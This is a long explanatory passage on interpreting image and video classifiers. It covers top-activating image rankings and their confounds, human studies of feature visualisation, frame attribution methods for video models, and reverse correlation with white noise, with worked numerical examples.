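They projected the activity back to the pixels by keeping the chosen activation, setting all the others in that layer to zero, and running the network's steps in reverse. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a neighbourhood, they put that value back in its original position. They then set negative values to zero and applied flipped versions of the layer's filters. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a picture of the structures in the patch that produced the activity.

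Zeiler and Fergus also checked such projections by occlusion. In three test photographs, the activity of the strongest feature map dropped sharply when the grey square covered the region highlighted in the projection. They didn't run this check on the grass feature map, so the projection is the only evidence that the map responds to grass. A direct test would cover the grass in each of the nine patches, then cover the foreground object instead, and compare the drops in activity.

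Grass may also affect class scores. *VITAL* (2025) presents a method for generating images that show what a network responds to, and applies it to recurring patterns in the internal activity of ResNet50. For the class "German shepherd", the top five patterns correspond to a dog's face, ear, leg and body, and to grass. For "bear", one of the five is water. These labels describe what the patterns look like, so they suggest hypotheses to test. Ranking photographs by the "German shepherd" score would probably not have suggested grass, because viewers would notice the dogs first.

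### What a ranking can't settle

Suppose every photograph in a pool shows either a dog on grass or neither a dog nor grass. The table gives the scores of four imaginary classifiers. The first responds only to dogs, the second only to grass, the third to either, and the fourth only to both together.

| Photograph | Dog | Grass | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
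| Dog on a beach | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty lawn | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pool contains only the kinds of photograph in the first and last rows. All four classifiers give these the same scores, so they rank the pool identically, however large it is. One photograph of a dog on a beach and one of an empty lawn are enough to tell the four apart. Hiding the dog in a photograph of a dog on grass approximates the empty lawn, and hiding the grass approximates the dog on a beach, but both bring back the problems of choosing a fill.

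A larger pool helps only if it contains the decisive cases. If one photograph in 10,000 shows an empty lawn, a random pool of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. Searching for such photographs directly is usually quicker than adding more at random.

The top images in a ranking may also be unlike the rest. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), Oikarinen and Weng used a program to describe in words what internal units respond to, and compared the descriptions with images from different parts of the ranking. The descriptions matched the top 0.1% of images quite well, but the top 1% and 5% began to include images only slightly related to them. Matches for colours and other simple features continued further down the ranking than matches for objects.

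Oikarinen and Weng point out that the pool contains few images of each object. In a pool of 50,000 images spread evenly over 1,000 classes, each class has 50 images, or 0.1%. Even a perfect detector of one class would run out of matching images after the top 50. The lower-ranked images are still informative because they show what the model responds to when the obvious object is missing.

Some units respond to several unrelated things. *VITAL* gives examples from ResNet50, including one channel that responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, another to mattresses and racing cars, and a third to submarines, lotion and bulbuls (a family of songbirds). The top nine images may show only one of these things. For example, a score might be 1 for any photograph with a burrito, 0.9 for any other photograph with a dog and 0 for the rest. If the pool has 50 photographs with burritos, the first dog without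 a burrito appears in 51st place, and someone who looks at only nine images would conclude that the score responds only to burritos. Removing the burrito photographs and ranking the pool again would reveal the dogs.

A network can be deliberately built so that the top natural images for a unit don't correspond to what the unit usually responds to. *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) explains how to do this. The risk matters most when the classifier comes from someone with a reason to hide how it works.

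### Testing a description on the whole pool

Many studies test a description by showing people the top images and asking whether it fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of high-scoring images that contain the described feature. Suppose the top 100 images in a pool of 10,000 all contain dogs. The description "dog" then has a recall of 100%, but so does "animal". If 1,000 images in the pool contain dogs, 900 of them scored too low to reach the top 100, and a person who sees only the top 100 cannot know this.

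Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead measure the correlation between the score and the feature over the whole pool:

ρ = average over all images i of (a_i − mean of a) × (c_i − mean of c) / (σ_a × σ_c)

Here a_i is the unit's activity for image i, or the class score if you are studying the output. The value c_i is 1 if the image contains the feature and 0 if not, and each σ is a standard deviation. The correlation falls if the feature often occurs in low-scoring images, so "animal" no longer does as well as "dog".

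Calculating a_i takes little compute, but people have to supply c_i. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one unit. Labelling a random sample is cheaper but tends to miss rare features. If a feature occurs in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 300 images has a 74% chance of not containing it.

They therefore choose images with unequal probabilities, favouring those that have unusual activity and in which an image-and-text model that takes little compute to run detects the feature. To correct for this, they weight each image in inverse proportion to its probability of being chosen, so an image that was 20 times as likely to be chosen counts a twentieth as much. This method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. Without a second model, the probabilities can depend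 on the square of the standardised activity alone, which worked less well but still much better than random sampling.

Labelling errors are a serious problem when the feature is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. If 100 images out of 10,000 contain the feature, a labeller with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. Several people therefore need to label each image, and the method for combining their answers should account for how rare the feature is.

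Even perfect labels can't separate features that always occur together. In the pool of dogs on grass, "dog" and "grass" each have a correlation of 1 with the score of all four classifiers. Testing what each classifier responds to still requires the image of the dog on a beach, the image of the empty lawn, or occlusion.

### Can people learn from the top images?

Two studies tested what people learn from highly ranked images. Both examined units inside InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, rather than class scores.

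*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can recognise what activates a feature map. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it least, and had to pick which of two new photographs also strongly activated it. The example images were photographs in some trials and, in others, synthetic images made by adjusting pixels step by step to raise or lower the feature map's activity.

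In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural examples and 82% with synthetic ones. Without examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with natural examples and 72% with synthetic ones. Experts did no better than lay people.

In the second experiment, accuracy was 73% when people saw a single strongly activating photograph and none from the bottom of the ranking, compared with 91% when they saw nine from each end. This is the best evidence for looking at several images from both ends, as in step 3 of the procedure.

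Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the ranking, so 92% is close to an upper limit on what people can learn from the examples. Even then, the researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and couldn't explain how the participants did it.

In a follow-up study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked which part of an image excites a unit. Participants now saw two copies of the same strongly activating photograph and had to pick the one that produced the higher activity. Each copy had a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the unit's activity most, and in the other where the activity stayed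 highest.

Each of the five conditions had 50 participants from Mechanical Turk, who saw either nine strongly activating examples or none. Two of the researchers also completed all the trials as experts.

| Examples | Mechanical Turk participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Natural | 67% | 73% |
| Five natural, four synthetic | 67% | 68% |
| Natural, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
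| None | 60% | 62% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic examples.) The examples helped only a little. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible, or by always choosing the copy whose square covered the area with less contrast.

The baseline for the 92% accuracy in the first study is about 50%, while the baseline for the 67% in the second is 60%. If we assume that in each trial a person either knows the answer from the examples or does as well as someone without examples, then people knew the answer in 84% of trials in the first study and only about 18% in the second.

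The example of dogs and grass shows why the first task is easier. Suppose a unit responds to grass and all nine examples show dogs on grass. A person who wrongly thinks the unit detects dogs will still pass the first task whenever the photograph with the grass also has a dog. In the second task, one square may cover the dog and the other the grass, and then the same person will choose wrongly. Someone who can sort photographs into high and low scores may therefore have learned only what usually appears alongside the cause.

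Other differences between the studies may account for some of the gap. The second study showed no weakly activating examples, and in some trials the two squares had fairly similar effects on the unit. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference between those effects. The blurred examples also complicate the explanation, because they showed people which patch mattered and still didn't help more than whole photographs. Perhaps people found it hard to recognise the same feature in a new photograph, or a square patch didn't isolate the feature well.

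### Later studies and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the first task on nine networks with more than 1,900 participants. With natural examples, participants were about 80% accurate for every network, and the larger and more recent networks were no easier to understand.

They then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from less extreme parts of the ranking, while still taking the examples from the ends. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, which is about 500th from the top in a pool of 50,000, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. The unit's activity declined smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images, so the harder photographs should have been much like the examples. People had learned to recognise the extremes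 without learning how the unit behaves on more ordinary images.

People can also solve the first task by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. They could still see the weakly activating examples. If those show corn, the photograph without corn is probably the right answer, whatever the unit detects.

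This affects comparisons between networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the new starting points, ViT-B/32 has the larger gain, about 27 percentage points against 23 for ResNet-50. The results of Borowski and colleagues may also partly reflect elimination, since their participants saw images from the bottom of the ranking too.

To keep people from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues asked them to click where they expected a feature to appear in a new photograph. They tested six vision transformers and analysed the answers of 377 participants across this task and another in which people described the feature in words. They used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a longer list of values, only a few of which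 are active at once, with the aim of giving each feature a single cause.

Participants saw nine top-ranked photographs, each with its RISE map, and a synthetic image, then clicked on a new photograph. A click scored 50 if it landed on a pixel with the average value of the new photograph's RISE map, and 100 if it landed on one with the highest value. The median score was 86 for a standard transformer trained on labelled images. For four newer general-purpose models of similar size, it was 79.7 (CLIP), 79.6 (DINOv3), 71.4 (SigLIP) and 71.0 (DINOv2).

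These scores suggest that people can learn where a feature appears when the examples come with maps. But both the hints and the correct answers came from RISE, so people may partly have learned to predict RISE. Scoring the same clicks with a different black-box method lowered the medians by 6 to 14 points. The order of the models stayed broadly similar, but with only six models this could be due to chance.

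In the description task, people were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest median for clicks and their descriptions of its features agreed with one another least. A person's confidence about what the top images have in common is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

The closest experiments on class scores used synthetic examples instead of top-ranked photographs. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the occlusion task with 19 output classes in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*. In a pilot with 42 people, those who saw no examples were right 83% of the time. One of the two squares often covered only background, so people could answer correctly by guessing that the network relied on the object. That guess fails for a classifier that relies on the background, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow.

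In the main study, which had 174 participants, Fel and colleagues moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object. Synthetic images from the standard method then gave no significant advantage over having no examples. Images from a new method at least doubled the odds of a correct answer, which would, for example, raise accuracy from 60% to at least 75%.

*VITAL* reports a similar test with 42 people, using four classes and nine internal units of ResNet50. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 100%, depending on how the synthetic examples were made. The paper reports no result for people who saw no examples. Such people reached 83% in a pilot, so it is hard to tell how much the examples contributed.

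## Ranking the frames of a video

How to rank the frames of a video depends on the model. An image classifier scores each frame separately, so you can sort the frames by score. A video classifier gives one score to a whole clip for a class such as "opening a door", and a frame's contribution to that score depends on which other frames the model sees.

### Sorting frames with an image classifier

Ranking video frames has the same confounds as ranking photographs, with the added problem that neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At 30 frames per second, a dog that faces the camera for half a second appears in 15 frames, which may take all of the top nine places. You can thin the list by keeping the highest-scoring frame, deleting all others within a second of it, and repeating this with the frames that remain. The list will still contain duplicates if the gap is too short, and can lose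 a separate event if it is too long.

The deleted neighbours are still useful for finding out why a score changes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so if their scores differ sharply, comparing them gives a better clue to the cause than comparing two unrelated photographs. For example, if the logit for "dog" falls from 9 to 4 as the dog turns its head and the lawn behind it stays the same, the lawn can't explain the fall.

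### Three rankings for a video classifier

Suppose a clip has three frames. A and A' are nearly identical pictures of a closed door, and C shows the door open. The model's score for "opening a door" is 1 if the input includes C and at least one of A and A', and 0 otherwise.

| Frame | Scored alone | Drop when left out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| A' (closed) | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
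| C (open) | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Suppose a video of a door opening has two frames of the closed door, A and A', and one of the open door, C. No single frame shows the door opening, so scoring each frame alone gives no ranking. Leaving out one frame at a time identifies C but misses the closed door, because A and A' can replace each other. The Shapley value, a frame's average contribution over all the orders in which the frames could be added, gives every frame some credit. C completes the evidence in the four of six orders where a closed-door frame comes before it, while A completes it only in the order C, A, A'.

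Even the Shapley values can mislead. The model needs a closed-door frame as much as an open-door one, yet the two closed-door frames together get only 1/3 of the credit. With n closed-door frames, C gets n/(n + 1) and each of the others gets 1/(n(n + 1)), so the combined share of the closed-door frames falls as n grows. In an eight-frame clip with seven closed-door frames, C gets 7/8 and each of the others gets 1/56.

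Tests on real models rank the three approaches similarly. In *Local Agnostic Video Explanations*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and Manresa-Yee (2024) divided videos into regions that can extend over several frames and compared six ways of hiding them on three video classifiers. Showing one region alone gave the worst deletion and insertion curves, hiding one region at a time came in the middle, and hiding many regions at once (with versions of RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP) did best. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that showing one region alone failed because an almost entirely black video is out of distribution. Another possible reason, suggested by the door example, is that one region doesn't contain enough evidence.

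### Element Shapley Values

Price and Damen (2020) adapted Shapley values to video frames in *Play Fair* and called the result Element Shapley Values. When some frames are removed, the others keep their original order. The score for an empty video is the share of training videos that belong to the class. Frames with positive values support the class, and Price and Damen call the rest distracting.

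Many video models accept only a fixed number of frames, so they can't score a clip with some frames missing. Price and Damen avoid filling the gaps by training a separate small model f_s for each length s from 1 to 8. They then combine these into one model that accepts a clip X of any length:

f_ms(X) = average over s of [ average of f_s(X') over all subsequences X' of length s ]

Here s runs up to 8 or the length of X, whichever is smaller. A larger network first extracts features from each frame, and only the small models run on each subsequence, so the method needs access to the network's internals.

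In *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha (2026) objects that the values then explain the combined model, not the original one. In the door example, suppose that f_1, f_2 and f_3 all follow the door rule perfectly. Single frames score 0, two of the three pairs score 1, and the full clip scores 1, so the combined model gives the clip (0 + 2/3 + 1)/3 = 0.56 instead of 1. If an empty clip scores 0, the Shapley values are 0.35 for C and 0.10 for each closed-door frame. These are 63% and 18% of the total, close to the original 67% and 17%. The objection matters more when the separately trained models have learned different things, and it does not apply if the combined model is the one used to classify videos.

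Computing exact values for a 49-frame video would take about 10^14 evaluations. Price and Damen reduce this to 49,000 by sampling subsequences of each length and growing them one frame at a time, which lets them reuse earlier results. On 16-frame clips, where they could compute the exact values, sampling less than 19% of the subsequences gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.99 with those values.

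Most of the experiments used TRN, a network that learns relations between frames, and Something-Something, a dataset of 174 actions with everyday objects. On average, four of the eight frames in a clip lowered the score of the correct class, and TRN kept its accuracy with six of the eight removed. Discarding the four lowest-ranked frames raised accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% using Grad-CAM's ranking and 7% using Integrated Gradients'. Some gain is expected, because the rankings use the correct label, which a classifier in actual use wouldn't have. The comparison between methods is fairer, since all three used the label.

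The values also showed which moments separate similar actions. For "plugging something into something", the late frames mattered most, because they distinguish this action from plugging something in and pulling it right out again. To explain a mistake, Price and Damen subtract a frame's value for the predicted class from its value for the correct class. In one misclassified clip, the frames showing a cable going into a laptop supported both classes, and the frame showing the cable coming out supported the correct class too little.

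The choice of method matters more for some models than for others. The correlations of Element Shapley Values with the other two methods were 0.60 and 0.56 for TRN, compared with 0.85 and 0.89 for TSN, which combines the scores of separate frames.

### Removing a frame changes the motion

If the model can't accept a shorter clip, a removed frame has to be replaced. Suppose a ball moves 10 pixels per frame, through positions 0, 10, 20 and 30. If a copy of the second frame replaces the third, the positions become 0, 10, 10 and 30, so the ball stops and then jumps 20 pixels. A drop in the score may come from the missing frame, the pause or the jump. Deleting the frame instead removes the pause but keeps the jump, and every later frame appears one frame earlier.

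Grey, blurred or average frames cause a flash and interrupt the motion. Interpolation, which generates an intermediate frame from its neighbours, keeps the motion smooth, but Wijayasingha points out that, like inpainting, it can bring back the missing content. Given frames with the ball at 10 and 30, an interpolator will place it at 20. Wijayasingha prefers copies of real frames, and one version of the method fills the same gap once from the past and once from the future, then averages the two scores.

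You can separate the effects of content and timing by changing the timing and keeping the content. *Temporal Preservation over Processing* (2026) describes such tests for video object detectors, including shuffling the frames, repeating some and hiding every second one. One test shuffles every frame except the last, which has the labelled objects. If accuracy stays high, the detector depends mainly on that last frame. If accuracy falls, the order of the earlier frames matters.

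### Temporal masks

Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Video Features*, search for the stretch of a clip that matters most, using the deletion masks that Fong and Vedaldi developed for still images. The mask has one number m_t between 0 and 1 for each frame. In the "freeze" version, each frame after the first becomes

new frame t = (1 − m_t) × frame t + m_t × new frame t − 1

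so a run of ones holds the last unmasked picture still. As with still images, gradient descent looks for a small, smooth mask that lowers the score. Once it has found a mask, a second test plays the masked frames in reverse, which keeps every picture and changes only the order.

For a clip of a person clapping, freezing the masked frames reduced one network's score from 0.999 to 0.026, but reversing them left it at 0.999. The score depended on the movement but not its direction, which makes sense because clapping looks much the same backwards.

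Mänttäri and colleagues compared I3D, a 3D convolutional network whose filters slide over time as well as space, with a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the frames in order and updates an internal memory. On 11 classes from Something-Something, the average mask covered 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the recurrent network. On KTH, a dataset of simple actions such as clapping and running, it covered 10.6 of 32 frames for I3D and 15.2 for the recurrent network. They conclude that I3D responds to shorter, more specific events.

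How the networks handle time may not fully explain the difference in mask length. I3D had more than nine times as many weights as the recurrent network and was more accurate. The search also often stopped with a mask too short to bring the recurrent network's score fully down, which suggests that 9.9 is, if anything, an underestimate.

The evidence on sensitivity to order is weaker. On average, freezing lowered I3D's score by 0.2 more than reversing did, compared with 0.08 for the recurrent network. Mänttäri and colleagues take this to mean that reversal matters relatively more to the recurrent network. But the difference would also be small if freezing the masked frames barely lowered the score. They also report the average ratio of the two drops, 8.4 for I3D and 2.6 for the recurrent network, but a less strict rule for excluding clips with tiny drops changes the averages to 215 and 4.9.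 Reversing whole clips from Something-Something gave clearer evidence that both networks depend heavily on order. It reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.43 to 0.09 for I3D and from 0.23 to 0.05 for the recurrent network.

A mask can also show that a model needs very little of the action to classify a video. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) fits separate masks for place and time to models of kitchen activities. For "wash", the time mask kept an average of 0.8 of 8 frames, and the classifier was still about 90% confident. The classifier may be recognising a sink or wet hands. You could test this by hiding them.

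### Grouping frames and finding sufficient sets

Wijayasingha's MoCKEFA, a recent method, tries to stop near-duplicate frames from diluting the credit. It merges neighbouring frames as long as one of them can replace the whole group without changing the model's output by more than a threshold, then calculates a Shapley value for each group. In the door example, A and A' merge, and the closed and open door get 1/2 each. Grouping also saves time, because 16 frames have 65,536 combinations while four groups have 16. However, the number of groups depends on the threshold. The method also tests each group separately, so small errors can add up when it replaces all the groups together.

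*Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, 2026) looks instead for small sets of frames that preserve the prediction by themselves. The search repeatedly removes the frame whose absence leaves the highest score, filling each gap with the nearest earlier frame that remains. It then restores frames, starting with the last one removed, until the score is close enough to the original. After finding one set, it removes those frames and searches the rest for another. Ranking 16 frames once takes up to 136 runs of the model.

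In the door example, the search finds a set made up of C and one closed-door frame, say A. It then removes both frames and ends, because A' can't support the class without C. A' never appears in a set, although it could have replaced A. Separate sets therefore reveal spare evidence only when the video contains a second complete set that shares no frames with the first.

Wijayasingha tested the rankings by adding frames in ranked order and averaging the score along the way. With V-JEPA 2, a large video transformer, on Something-Something, the new method reached 0.783, compared with 0.573 for sampled Shapley values and 0.572 for a random order. The new method has an advantage because its search optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The poor result for Shapley values is more surprising, because in the door clip exact values always put C first, so the first two frames are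 always enough, while a random order achieves this only two thirds of the time. The estimates may have used too few samples, or the evidence in these clips may be so evenly spread that no ranking of single frames helps much.

Dilution also complicates results from models that answer questions about videos. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) found that single frames had low Shapley values in models that take long videos as input. In one case, a frame that showed the relevant object had a value close to zero. The paper treats this as evidence that relevant frames don't necessarily guide the model. That may be right, but a frame with many near-duplicates would get a value close to zero even if the model relied on what it shows. Testing the model with every frame that shows the object removed would distinguish the two explanations.

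### Hiding regions in space and time

Ranking whole frames doesn't show where in a frame the evidence lies. The simplest way to extend the sliding window to video is to cover the same square in several consecutive frames, but a moving object soon leaves that square.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) extend extremal perturbations to video in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*. They search for the highest-scoring mask that keeps a fixed fraction of the video's pixels and blurs the rest, so the mask can keep more pixels in some frames than in others. With smoothing only within each frame, the search tended to favour the first and last frames for one network and the early frames for another. The full method, spatio-temporal extremal perturbation (STEP), therefore rewards masks whose visible pixels cluster in small ellipsoids, 11 pixels wide and high and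 7 frames long, which can join into tubes that follow an object.

In one test, Li and colleagues extended kitchen clips with neighbouring footage that didn't show the action, then checked whether the highest-ranked frame fell within the action. Clustering raised the success rate from 34% to 47% for a 3D convolutional network and from 31% to 49% for a recurrent one. Ordinary smoothing over time did almost as well, with 46% and 47%.

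The smallest fraction of a video's pixels that preserved the score was 6.4% on one dataset and 17.0% on another for the convolutional network, and 15.7% and 28.0% for the recurrent one. This agrees with the longer temporal masks that Mänttäri and colleagues found for their recurrent network, although in both studies the networks differed in more than how they handled time.

A longer study by the same team, *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021), found that the important region was not always the person acting. For a basketball action, it could be the backboard. STEP did less well where motion matters most. With a 3D convolutional network on Something-Something, its average insertion score was 0.39, compared with 0.54 for Grad-CAM, whose maps for this network have an eighth of the video's resolution in time. Li and colleagues suggest that the network depends more on continuous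 regions than on details in particular frames. The insertion test may also favour large, continuous regions because they restore intact motion.

Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2023), in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, make the window follow the object. They place 196 windows of 16 by 16 pixels on the first frame and move each one by the optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. They then combine each window with others that move similarly, so one mask can cover most of a person. The table compares this method with fixed boxes 8 frames long and with STEP, on videos of human actions. Cells with two values show results for the 3D convolutional networks R3D and R(2+1)D.

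| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Peak on the person | Seconds per map (R3D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boxes | 0.149 / 0.204 | 0.631 / 0.658 | 66% / 72% | 4.8 |
| STEP | 0.145 / 0.147 | 0.555 / 0.597 | 71% / 69% | 18.7 |
| Flow masks | 0.155 / 0.180 | 0.671 / 0.702 | 73% / 79% | 0.7 |

The flow masks, which follow the object, gave the best insertion scores and the most peaks on the person. STEP had better deletion scores than the flow masks for both networks, and even fixed boxes beat them on deletion for R3D. The peaks show that the maps found the person, but the network may not have relied on the person.

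Each flow mask hides its target from the first frame until the target leaves the picture, so the resulting drop shows that the object mattered but not when. Fixed boxes can start at different times, so they give some information about timing. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also point out that flow masks work poorly with cuts, camera movement and objects that enter after the first frame, since no window starts on them. For such videos, you could start new windows after each cut and limit each one to a few frames, though this takes more runs.

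## Using random noise as the stimulus

In photographs, dogs often appear with grass, and a ranking alone can't show which of the two the classifier responds to. Random noise avoids this problem because each pixel is drawn independently, so whatever the high-scoring patterns have in common comes from the classifier or from chance. The drawback is that the classifier has to score images unlike anything in its training data.

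The technique is called reverse correlation, because the experimenter works back from the responses to the stimuli that produced them. It comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* traces it to research on hearing by Albert Ahumada and colleagues, although most later work was on vision. In a typical experiment, a person looks at two line segments through visual noise and judges whether they are aligned. The noise sometimes makes aligned lines look misaligned, or the reverse. Averaging the noise separately for each answer shows where on the screen it influenced the person's judgments.

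The method can work even when there is nothing to see but noise. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues, in *Acquiring Visual Classifiers from Human Imagination*, generated 100,000 random patterns and asked people online which ones looked like cars. The average of the chosen patterns looks like a car, with a darker road below it and a lighter sky above. When the question was about sports balls, the average was reddish for workers in India and brown or orange for workers in the United States, which the researchers link to cricket balls and to American footballs or basketballs. (The noise was not in the pixels themselves. The researchers drew random values for image features and used a program to turn them into pictures, so some of the realism may come from that program.)

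### The formula and its assumptions

For a classifier with two classes, A and B, that sees only noise, the classification image is

c = (average of the patterns labelled A) − (average of the patterns labelled B)

When the noise covers a picture, the picture itself also affects the answer, so the experimenter keeps the trials for each picture separate. With pictures X and Y and answers "X" and "Y", Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, give the formula as

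C = (N_XX + N_YX) − (N_XY + N_YY)

Here N_XY is the average noise over the trials that showed X and got the answer "Y", and the other terms follow the same pattern.

The formula has a precise meaning when the decision is linear. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, perhaps with some random error, and answers "X" if the total reaches a threshold. In the patterns that get the answer "X", pixels with large positive weights tend to be bright and pixels with large negative weights tend to be dark. Murray and Gold note that the expected classification image is then proportional to the list of weights, called the template. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* calls a linear template a strong assumption and warns that the image may be distorted if the assumption fails.

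The noise also has to be white, meaning that the pixels vary independently and by the same amount. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.8 and the classifier uses only the left one. If the left pixel averages 0.5 in class A, the right pixel averages 0.4, although the classifier ignores it. Multiplying the averages by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix, which records how the pixels vary together, corrects them to 0.5 and 0.

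### How many patterns it takes

Take a linear classifier of images with 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total. Give every pixel the same weight, draw its brightness from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set the threshold so that each class gets half of the patterns. For any linear classifier with balanced classes and no random error, the expected difference between the class averages at pixel i is

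2 × √(2/π) × w_i / √(Σ_k w_k²)

With 784 equal weights, the last fraction is 1/28 and the difference is 0.057. A single pattern gives almost no information about a pixel, because the pixel's standard deviation is about 18 times the difference.

Each average is over N/2 patterns, so the standard error of the difference is 2/√N. With 10,000 patterns it is 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.057/0.02 = 2.85. This is low for a whole map, because even if the classifier ignored all 784 pixels, about three of them would reach a ratio this large, positive or negative, by chance.

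The number of patterns needed grows in proportion to the number of pixels that share the evidence. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 192 times as many, so the same ratio takes about 1.9 million patterns. Concentrated evidence is much easier to find. If only 49 pixels mattered, all equally, their ratio after 10,000 patterns would be 11.4, whatever the size of the image.

Coarser noise needs fewer patterns. Noise made of blocks 16 pixels wide has only 196 grey values on a 224-pixel image, so about 2,500 patterns give a ratio of 2.85. But the map can't show anything smaller than a block.

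A simple check is to split the patterns into two random halves, make a map from each and correlate the two maps. If the weights in the 784-pixel example had the same average size but varied around zero instead of being equal, two maps from 5,000 patterns each should have a correlation of about 0.8. A correlation near zero means the maps are mostly sampling noise, even if someone can see a face in one of them.

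### Ranking the noise

A classifier that outputs scores gives more information than one that outputs only labels. You could rank the patterns by score and average the highest-scoring ones, as with photographs, or multiply each pattern by its score minus the average score and average the products. The table compares these options for the linear classifier with 784 equal weights.

| Use of the patterns | Ratio with 10,000 patterns | Patterns needed for a ratio of 3 |
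|---|---|---|
| Multiply each pattern by its score | 3.6 | 7,100 |
| Top quarter minus bottom quarter | 3.2 | 8,700 |
| One class minus the other | 2.85 | 11,100 |
| Top tenth minus bottom tenth | 2.8 | 11,500 |
| Top tenth only | 2.0 | 22,900 |

The top tenth alone does worst. Its patterns show a stronger effect, 0.063 per pixel compared with 0.028 for the average of a whole class, but there are only 1,000 of them. Subtracting the bottom tenth recovers most of the loss, which is another reason to look at both ends of a ranking. Even so, keeping only the extremes of a ranking discards information if the model is linear. If the model were exactly linear and its scores were exact, noise would be unnecessary, since one blank image and one image for each pixel would give all the weights in 785 runs.

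Scores also help when there are many classes. If the classifier never picks a class, there are no patterns to average for it, but every pattern still has a logit for that class. Multiplying each pattern by its logit and averaging the results gives a map for the class.

### A million patterns on handwritten digits

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a small convolutional network that classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, showed it one million white noise patterns and averaged the patterns it assigned to each digit. The network labelled most of the noise "8". Borji and Lin suggest this is because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits.

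The averages for 0 to 7 are easy to recognise as digits, and they begin to look like digits after about 10,000 patterns. When Borji and Lin fed the ten averages back to the network, it classified nine correctly but classified the average "8" pattern as a 2, so the average of many patterns in a class need not belong to that class.

Borji and Lin did the same with logistic regression, a linear classifier with an accuracy of 92.5%. Its averages don't look like digits, and neither do those of two other kinds of neural network. To measure how much information the maps contain, Borji and Lin used each set of ten maps as a crude classifier. It multiplies a test digit by each map, pixel by pixel, sums the products and chooses the map with the largest total.

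| Templates | Do they look like digits? | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | Mostly | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from logistic regression | No | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | Yes | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | not reported | 83.8% |

Guessing would give 10%. The readable maps contain less usable information than the unreadable ones. Borji and Lin take the readable maps as a hint that convolutional networks extract features as human vision does. A simpler explanation may be that small sliding filters tend to treat neighbouring pixels alike, which makes the maps smoother and their patterns easier to see, while logistic regression can give neighbouring pixels unrelated weights. The same kind of network also produced unreadable maps for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Used as templates, those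 maps reached 23.7% accuracy, not far below the 28.7% for the averaged training photographs.

The accuracies aren't a fair comparison of the two classifiers, because a template is linear and can't reproduce the non-linear steps of a convolutional network. Even for logistic regression, the gap between 47.6% and 83.8% shows that a million patterns recovered only part of the available information. Uneven classes may be one reason. In a test with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, 484,047 of one million patterns of a different kind of noise fell in the most common class and 3 in the rarest. An average of three patterns has about 400 times the sampling error of the average for the most common class.

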